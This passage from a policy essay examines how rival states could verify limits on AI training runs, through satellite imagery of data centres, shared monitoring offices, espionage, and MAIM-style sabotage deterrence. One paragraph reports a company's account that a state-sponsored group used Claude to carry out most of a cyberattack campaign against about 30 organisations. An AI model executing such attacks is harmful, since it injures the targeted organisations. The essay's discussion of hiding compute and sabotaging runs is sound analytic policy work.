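If the United States and China relied on public evidence alone, China would therefore have the better view. A Chinese analyst can read American permits, tax agreements and companies' reports to investors online. An American analyst studying China has fewer such documents, although Huawei's own material and a local government's announcement did help with Horinger.

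Open sources are also better for measuring known sites than for finding secret ones. Epoch AI usually learns of a data centre from news reports, company announcements or other databases, and a government hiding a training run would try to keep the site out of all of them. Its analysts find some sites by accident, such as the unfamiliar Amazon and Microsoft buildings they came across while looking for a Meta site in Ohio. But they acknowledge that they miss many sites below 100 MW, and a 10 MW site could exceed the lower of the proposed compute thresholds in days.

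### What the images leave out

Compute thresholds apply to training runs, which a photograph of a building does not show. If the three running buildings at Horinger did nothing but train one model, they would reach 10²⁴ operations in about nine hours and 10²⁷ in about a year, under the previous section's assumptions about chip speed. Given the uncertainty about the chips, the second figure could be anywhere from seven months to more than two years. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI uses to rate chips, would roughly halve these times.

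Under the lower threshold, B could complete a forbidden run overnight, and the roof would look the same the next morning.

The images also do not show what the chips are working on. TechNode (2026), citing people familiar with the project, reported in September that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia to answer users' questions, and had no current plans to train models on them. DeepSeek could later train models on them without changing anything visible from space. Photographs taken weeks apart also would not capture the pattern in power use that a meter can detect.

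The customer is often unknown too. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes a Chinese site with 221 MW of IT power whose chips ByteDance "possibly" owns and uses. For an American site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* rates Google's ownership of the chips as confident but their use by Google DeepMind as speculative. If two companies each rent half of a building, A can't tell whether it is seeing two permitted runs or one forbidden run.

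Photographs also leave gaps in time. Globaia's chart connects observations with straight lines, although nobody knows what happened between them. The public record for Horinger has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, a gap longer than one of A and B's half-year rounds.

### How public the signal is

Published estimates are close to a public signal because each government can assume that the other reads them. Government A can also ask Government B about a site in Epoch AI's database without exposing an informant, much as the United States used commercial photographs of Russian troops to support its warnings in 2021. B could then refer to the same image of the site in its answer.

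However, the sharing is incomplete. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that SemiAnalysis sells its model to companies, and that Epoch AI publishes its method without explaining in detail how to interpret the images. Two agencies could buy the same image and count its cooling fans differently. Each would probably then adjust the public figure using its own secret evidence, without telling the other.

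An order for new images is private as well. If A asks a company to photograph a remote valley, B learns nothing from the order. But the supplier learns where A is looking, and its home government might too. B would therefore have reason to avoid American companies when checking a site that Washington didn't know it suspected.

### When governments and companies withhold images

A government can suddenly cut off access to commercial satellite images. In March 2025, during a dispute with President Zelensky, the Trump administration suspended Ukraine's access to a US government system for distributing them. Maxar, which supplied images through the system, confirmed that the government had made the decision. Ukraine regained access within days, after agreeing to an American ceasefire proposal. Maxar's imaging business, now called Vantor, also took the pictures that Cottier and Bye used to count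 the cooling towers at Horinger.

The restrictions during the 2026 war with Iran lasted longer. According to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026), American companies began withholding images of the region in April at Washington's request. *250 000 снимков показывают масштабы разрушений в Иране* (Кенер, 2026) reports that Planet Labs reopened access in July to about 250,000 images taken since 9 March.

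Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported on 29 November that Washington had asked companies to limit distribution of satellite images because Iran might use them to target American troops. Three days later, the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il (2026) reported that companies were limiting their coverage of the region.

These were requests, but companies have reason to comply. Ballinger, who uses satellite images to monitor conflicts, points out in *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026) that the American government is their biggest customer. He suspects that officials also want to hide the damage from American strikes. The danger to troops may be real, but a customer who receives no picture can't tell which motive mattered more. A government could likewise cite the risk of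 sabotage to block images of its data centres, and that risk might be real even if the government was also hiding a training run.

European images were not fully independent of Washington either. The Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026) reported that the EU had delayed Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of parts of the Middle East by 24 hours. On 26 May the United States had asked for a delay, and on 13 July the foreign ministers of all 27 member states agreed to one. The EU was also restricting images in November, according to Noovo Info's *L’UE restreint la diffusion de ses images satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

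For data centres, the length of the interruption matters most. A one-day delay can protect soldiers, but it hardly affects estimates of a site that takes about two years to build. An interruption of several months is more serious. Between early March and mid-May 2026, another building at Horinger began operating and the site's estimated computing capacity more than doubled. A blackout like the one in the Middle East would have hidden this growth until July.

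### Would a rival trust the pictures?

China has little reason to rely on American companies for images of American data centres, since Washington could block them when China needed them most. China has its own spy satellites and commercial suppliers, including Chang Guang, which operates more than 100 imaging satellites. In April 2025 the US State Department accused Chang Guang of supplying images that helped the Houthis in Yemen attack American ships, which the company denied. Washington can't block images from Chinese satellites as easily as it can influence the American company Planet Labs.

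Chinese suppliers would probably be just as reluctant to sell detailed pictures of sensitive sites in China. But each country's companies have less reason to protect the other country's secrets, so buyers with access to both countries' suppliers would get a fuller view. Many third countries would need both because they have too few satellites of their own.

European suppliers can help settle disagreements. Airbus sells images sharp enough for Epoch AI's work. Sentinel-2 images are free but much coarser, with pixels no smaller than ten metres, so they can confirm that a building exists but not how many fans are on its roof. Even this limited confirmation can be valuable. In May, The Washington Post used satellite pictures from Iranian state-affiliated media to document damage at American bases. Kelevitch reports that the Post checked 109 of the 128 pictures against Sentinel-2 images. Reporters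 could use evidence from a hostile government because an independent source had photographed the same places.

Forgery makes such checks more important. In June, the Israeli news site Ynet (2026) described AI-manipulated satellite pictures and decoy targets in the war between Israel, the United States and Iran. Forgeries can support a false accusation and make it easier for a guilty government to dismiss a genuine picture.

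A made-up example shows how much the possibility of forgery could matter. Suppose a third country thinks there is a 5% chance that B has a hidden site, and then A publishes a picture of one. If A would have such a picture 50% of the time when the site existed and 1% of the time when it didn't, the third country's estimate rises to about 72%. If the possibility of forgery raises that 1% to 10%, the estimate rises to only about 21%.

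Data centres are easier to check than missile strikes because they stay in place, so anyone who doubts a picture can order another from a supplier in a different country. A decoy is harder to expose than a faked picture, because every genuine photograph would show the same fake equipment. B could install fans above an empty hall to inflate its apparent capacity, or hide capacity by putting its chips in a building with no visible fans.

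### What an AI version of the seismic network could measure

No single government controls who receives data from the test-ban treaty's monitoring network. Stations around the world send their measurements to a data centre in Vienna, which makes the raw data and its analysis available to all member states. A government doesn't have to decide whether sharing a seismic record would expose a source, and it knows that its rivals can examine the same record. The treaty's organisation leaves the final judgment about an event to the member states, so they can still disagree, as they do about the 2020 tremor at Lop Nor.

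A and B could copy this arrangement with a joint office that bought images of every declared site on fixed dates from suppliers under at least two jurisdictions. The office would send the original files to both governments at the same time, with digital signatures that would reveal any later changes. It could use the images to estimate each site's IT power and report which buildings had opened. It could also search other land for unfamiliar substations and cooling equipment and, with permission, add readings from electricity meters.

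The mistake at Fairwater shows what sharing would add. Suppose A's agency made the same mistake in a secret estimate, crediting a site in B with 1.5 gigawatts. B would know which equipment it had installed but not that A had misidentified it, so B could not correct the error. If both governments received the estimate, B could provide the condensers' specifications within a day.

Seismometers can detect an underground explosion from thousands of kilometres away, even if the host government doesn't cooperate. A training run sends out no comparable signal. It gives off heat and uses electricity, but so does other computing. The office could report that B had 200 MW more cooling than it had declared, but not what B had used the extra capacity for.

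Governments can interrupt a shared network too. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test site, several Russian stations that measure airborne radioactivity stopped sending data to Vienna. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sending the data was voluntary. B could not switch off a foreign satellite, but the satellite company's home government could stop the company from delivering its pictures. An agreement could therefore require the owner of a declared site to admit inspectors whenever the joint office went more than, say, 60 days without a usable image.

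## Incidents and models: espionage on AI developers as monitoring and as attack

To learn what B's chips are computing without B's permission, A's agencies have to get into B's laboratories by recruiting an employee, planting a device or breaking into the network. Any of these could reveal a hidden training run, but could also give A a copy of B's best model, its research methods or a way to wreck its next project.

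B's security staff may catch the intruder and see which files someone opened, but not know what A planned to do with them. An agency that reads a data centre's records this month could use the same access to damage a training run next month. In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Buchanan (2017) describes this as a general problem between states. Governments break into each other's networks partly to protect themselves, but the victim has good reason to suspect an attack.

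| What A gets into | What it shows about compliance | What else it gives A |
|---|---|---|
| **Records of which chips ran which job** | Whether a large undeclared run took place | The pace of B's research and how fast it can mobilise computing |
| **Internal network traffic** | Whether thousands of chips are working on one task | Bottlenecks that an attacker could exploit |
| **Conversations between managers** | Plans for hidden runs | Product plans, research and government work |
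| **The finished model's files** | The model's size, but only a rough idea of the computation behind it | The model itself |

### When checking helps the checker attack

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, modelled this problem for weapons in general. B can secretly arm, and A watches for it. B can either open up to inspectors or stay closed, which leaves A with only its own intelligence. If the deal fails, A can respond with anything from sanctions or an arms race to war. For AI, the secret arming can be a hidden training run.

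A deal has to meet two requirements. A must be likely enough to catch B cheating, and what A learns along the way must not help it so much in a conflict that it would rather exploit the knowledge than keep the deal. When B stays closed, only the first requirement matters, and it takes the form

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k.

Here λ is the chance that one round of arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that A detects a failed round. S is the value the deal saves for A and B together. W is what B would get from a conflict once armed, V is what it gets if the deal collapses, and k is the cost of arming. The left side is the most B can lose by cheating, and the right side is what it hopes to gain.

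In a made-up example, δ is 0.9 and everything in dispute is worth 10. A conflict today would give A 6 and B 2 and destroy the rest, whereas a newly armed B would get 8. Each round of arming lowers B's payoff by 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success. With these numbers, A has to detect at least 43% of the unsuccessful rounds. If its informants and satellites detect that many, B doesn't have to let anyone in.

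If they manage only 20%, B has to let inspectors in, and the second requirement applies. Suppose inspectors would catch 60% of the unsuccessful rounds but would also improve A's prospects in a conflict at B's expense. If A's prospects rise from 6 to 6.5, both sides still prefer the deal. Above about 6.9, no division of the 10 satisfies both. A would do better to use what it had learned, and B would refuse the inspectors because it expects this.

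If inspections gave A no such advantage, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a large enough gain from cheating can prevent cooperation even with perfect monitoring. The models differ because Coe and Vaynman assume that rounds are short, so A can usually react before B has finished arming, and that B would arm anyway without a deal, so A loses nothing by trying one.

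The model also makes a deal easier by assuming that A's signal is public and never raises a false alarm. Coe and Vaynman say that a modest rate of false alarms would make deals harder without changing the main result. Their online appendix extends that result to two states that can both arm. They don't consider the case where A keeps its findings secret, which adds the difficulties of private monitoring.

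The historical evidence includes a case in which espionage was enough to monitor an arms limit. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their largest warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers were very likely to notice it. The same governments failed to limit aircraft. Factories could switch from civilian to military planes, so only inspectors could have verified a limit, and Britain feared that they would discover how badly its forces were equipped. A large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, but telling what it is used for is as hard as telling whether a factory is making civilian or military planes.

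The archives show that officials worried about exposing secrets, but they can't show that governments would have agreed without that worry. Interwar governments had other reasons to distrust one another.

### Inspectors and spies in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a United Nations commission called UNSCOM searched Iraq for banned weapons. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* describes January 1999 newspaper reports that the United States had used the commission's work to spy on Saddam Hussein's security services. According to those reports, the information helped Washington choose targets for its air strikes in December 1998.

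The Clinton administration confirmed part of the story, saying that it had installed equipment at UNSCOM's request to intercept Iraqi radio messages, had given UNSCOM the information about weapons and had kept the rest. Officials blamed Iraq for the overlap between intelligence on its weapons and on its regime, saying that the same institutions guarded both.

CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* summarises a more serious accusation that The Washington Post made in March 1999. The Post alleged that American agents working as UN technicians hid antennas in UNSCOM's remote cameras and listened to the Iraqi military, and that UNSCOM neither knew about this nor benefited from it. White House spokesman David Leavy acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence, but said that all of it was meant to support the inspections and none had served efforts to overthrow the regime.

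By then the inspections had ended. Iraq had accused UNSCOM of spying, barred its American staff and, in October 1998, stopped cooperating, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Coe and Vaynman argue that Saddam obstructed inspectors mainly to protect himself. The office that had hidden weapons also ran his personal security, and he lived in the palaces that inspectors wanted to search. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

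Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. But American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as a sign of guilt. How much a refusal proves depends on how often an innocent government would refuse. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and a guilty B would refuse inspectors 90% of the time. If an innocent B would refuse 10% of the time, a refusal raises A's estimate of guilt to 90%. If an innocent B fears spies and would refuse 60% of the time, the estimate rises only to 60%. Infiltrating an inspectorate therefore makes later refusals harder to interpret, including refusals by other countries that have heard about it.

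In 1999, a UN panel recommended hiring inspectors as UN employees where possible, rather than borrowing experts from governments (Arms Control Association, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). This would make infiltration harder but not impossible. AI inspections would also need people who understand the largest training systems, and most such people work for the companies that would be inspected.

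### The feedback loop

Better sensors could help by letting A check from a distance, but Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, warns that they also collect more military information. Vaynman assesses new technologies by how they affect what a state can see alone, how easily a state can hide things, and whether an inspector can demonstrate control over the information collected. Small satellites, drones and AI may help on one of these counts and hurt on another.

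Daley's *Proving the Negative* (August 2026) applies these ideas to an agreement much like the one between A and B, but with a joint technical secretariat. Daley argues that the difficulties reinforce one another. B fears what A could infer from monitoring data, so it provides less. A is then less sure that B is complying, and opponents of the agreement in A's government demand stricter checks, which require more access and so increase B's original fear.

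AI speeds up the loop. Software that can spot a forbidden run in a stream of records can also extract secrets from it. B has to consider what A might infer from today's records using the tools available in five years, and A has to worry that AI will help B cheat.

The weakest part of the loop is the political decision about how much uncertainty a government should accept, which no instrument can settle. In early 1963, Moscow offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, and Washington wanted seven. Daley points out that neither number came from seismology. The treaty that followed left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

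Daley bases the loop on an argument about incentives and does not measure its strength. The loop need not escalate indefinitely. If each new demand exposes fewer secrets than the last, A and B may reach a point that both can accept. Daley's remedy, which the article calls "filterability", works by reducing what each check reveals. The system should give a narrow answer about compliance, and B should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and passed on.

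The 1980s negotiations on intermediate-range missiles offer a precedent. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it couldn't accept Soviet inspectors at home on the same terms. The eventual solution, as Coe and Vaynman describe it, was a sensor at a single factory that could tell whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

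A training run is harder to isolate than a missile at a factory gate. Even a power meter that reported only "training" or "not training" once a day would reveal, over a year, when each of B's laboratories started and finished its projects. Daley therefore wants researchers to test what a system leaks when someone queries it repeatedly and combines the answers with other data. Methods that prove facts about AI work while disclosing little else have succeeded in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that they would withstand a state adversary.

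Daley also proposes agreed tests of evasion methods, with independent replication and published margins of uncertainty. Critics would then find it harder to defeat an agreement by imagining cleverer ways to cheat. These measures would not restrain A's intelligence agencies, which could combine the official answers with stolen information. Daley expects the measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

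### Theft and bugging inside American companies

The AI espionage case tested most thoroughly in court ended with the court doubting that a government was involved. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined Google in 2019. Prosecutors said that he began taking documents about its AI supercomputers three years later, while a young Chinese company was trying to hire him. His lawyers told the jury that he never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). In January 2026, the San Francisco jury convicted him on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026).

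On 20 August, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explains that prosecutors had to show Ding intended or knew his conduct would benefit China's government, and that the evidence was insufficient. The theft convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026).

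The US government still treated the theft as a matter between states. In October it imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities connected with Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing his conviction (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). An 11-day trial with witnesses and thousands of pages of documents couldn't prove that he meant to help Beijing. An intelligence agency that has to judge a suspected spy within days will usually have less evidence than the court did.

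The charges against a Saudi engineer at OpenAI are still only allegations. *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes the criminal complaint. OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in the executive conference room on 30 September, and police arrested the engineer on 9 October. Prosecutors later said that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (CBS News, 2026). *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that in November prosecutors alleged that he was affiliated with the Saudi government and had copied confidential files.

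OpenAI's managers used the room to discuss research, products and dealings with governments. If a foreign state had planted a recorder there to check compliance with a treaty, it would also have collected secrets unrelated to compliance. Ding's documents, in contrast, described how Google trains large models, and a state could have learned little from them about whether any particular training run was legal.

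### Intrusions and copying from outside

Companies have also reported attacks from outside. In October 2024, OpenAI said that a group it suspected of being based in China had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malicious software to the company's employees, but that the attempt had failed. In November 2025, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Claude carried out most of the operation, and the targets were mainly other companies and governments. These attributions are the companies' own, and Beijing regularly denies carrying out cyberattacks.

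An earlier intrusion shows how uncertain a victim can be about who is responsible. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system the year before and stolen details of its technology from staff discussions. The company's executives didn't tell the FBI because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no links to a foreign government. They may well have been right, but a careful state would also have tried to make the hacker look like a private individual.

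The accusations of large-scale copying in 2026 mostly concern distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. This doesn't require breaking into anyone's systems. Companies often distill their own models, but American developers usually forbid competitors to distill theirs. In February, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, citing account data and network addresses. The three companies did not immediately respond to reporters' requests for comment.

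Distillation has almost no value for monitoring. It can reveal how capable a model is, but not how much computation went into it or whether its owner is hiding another model. Two states could therefore ban distillation without making compliance harder to check, but a ban on recruiting engineers would make it harder.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

One influential proposal treats access to a rival's laboratories as a source of stability. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the company Scale AI, describe Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name alludes to mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side can attack without being destroyed in return.

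Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI would endanger its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control of its own system. Its rivals would therefore use espionage to detect the project and then sabotage it covertly, for example by corrupting a training run. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks and finally to strikes on data centres. A government that expected this would not make the attempt. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the major powers are already roughly in this position, and want to make it more stable by clarifying the steps of escalation and building data centres far from cities.

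MAIM requires no declarations or inspectors, and A doesn't need B's permission to look. But MAIM depends even more on intelligence than an agreement does, because a mistake leads to an attack instead of a complaint. If A sabotaged projects based on a single alarm like the one in the earlier example, about two out of three of its victims would have done nothing wrong.

Critics have disputed the comparison with nuclear weapons. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr point out in RAND's *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would strike first, at a project that hasn't yet harmed anyone, and the target may be a nuclear power. Abecassis argues in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the moment when AI begins to improve itself rapidly may be hard to see from outside and may leave too little time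 to act, so states would need to draw the line earlier, at something they could observe. Hendrycks and a colleague, Adam Khoja, have replied that deterrence doesn't require exact red lines.

Private monitoring also makes it harder to deter B through covert sabotage. The sabotage deters B only if B recognises it and knows the reason, but an agency that wants to use its access again will try to make the damage look like an accident. Accidents are common, and 419 unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 in 54 days. If A secretly caused one more, B might just restart the run. Announcing the sabotage would make the warning clear, but B would then close the security gap that A had used.

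B may also mistake a genuine fault for sabotage by A. Each false suspicion gives B a reason to prepare sabotage of its own, even if neither state has broken any rule.

### Would better security blind the monitors?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want companies to protect their models from terrorists and other criminals. These aims are compatible if security stops criminals but not the intelligence services of great powers. That level of security is hard to maintain, because a rival's agency that can enter a laboratory to check for danger can also steal from it.

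In the numerical version of Coe and Vaynman's model, A had to detect at least 43% of the unsuccessful rounds of arming. Suppose A's informants and hackers detect 50%, so the two states don't need inspectors. If B then tightens security to keep out thieves and A's detection rate falls to 20%, the agreement is no longer stable, even though B's intentions haven't changed. B could save the agreement by admitting inspectors when it tightens security, provided that the inspectors don't give A too great an advantage.

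Some security measures, such as limits on outgoing data, would interfere less with monitoring than others, because a model is a much larger file than a message reporting that someone trained it. A model with a trillion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts) takes up about a terabyte at one byte each. If a laboratory limited outgoing data from a training site to one megabit a second, stealing the whole file over the network would take about three months. A message that an undeclared training run had begun would take a fraction of a second to send, and an engineer could also memorize it and pass it on after leaving the building.

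Limits on copying would therefore protect B's models while leaving A some chance of learning about a hidden run. They would protect research ideas less well, because an engineer can remember an idea without copying anything. Background checks and rules limiting employees to the information their jobs require would protect both models and ideas, but they would also deprive A of the people best placed to report a violation. An agreement that required such measures would need to provide another way to get the information they hide, perhaps through whistleblower protections like those in the draft treaty on superintelligence.

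### Spying by tacit rule

Although arms treaties never protected human spies, A and B could tolerate some spying in practice. B would keep catching A's agents, but it wouldn't treat each discovery as an attack or stop declaring its training runs.

Washington and Moscow behaved somewhat like this. In 1985 the FBI arrested John Walker, a former navy communications specialist who had sold American naval codes to the Soviet Union for about 17 years. The information could have been disastrous in a war, yet Reagan and Gorbachev met in Geneva that November, and two years later they signed the treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Each government expected the other to spy, so it could infer little from an arrest about the other's intentions towards arms control. The precedent is imperfect, because a stolen AI model would give A the thing that the agreement was meant to limit, whereas stolen codes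 didn't give Moscow American missiles.

A rule for AI would probably have to distinguish looking from copying and from doing damage. B might overlook an intruder that read its chip records but respond firmly to one that copied a model or altered a training run. B's investigators could often tell looking from copying by how much data had left its systems. Damage is harder to recognise, and an intruder that has only looked so far may be preparing to copy or damage something.

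Nobody could write such a rule down without admitting to espionage, so A and B would have to learn it from each other's reactions. Those reactions would come from many different people and organizations. A prosecutor who catches an engineer passing files to A has no authority to excuse it as treaty monitoring, and a company that finds an intruder will shut the intruder out and may tell the press. A's leaders would then have to work out whether a public arrest reflected B's policy or only a prosecutor doing their job.

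The two governments could openly state a narrower version without admitting anything. Their agreement could allow either side to suspend its declarations over proven sabotage of a training run, but not over the discovery of a spy. B would still have to prove that a failed run was sabotage, and might have to reveal to A how its own security works.
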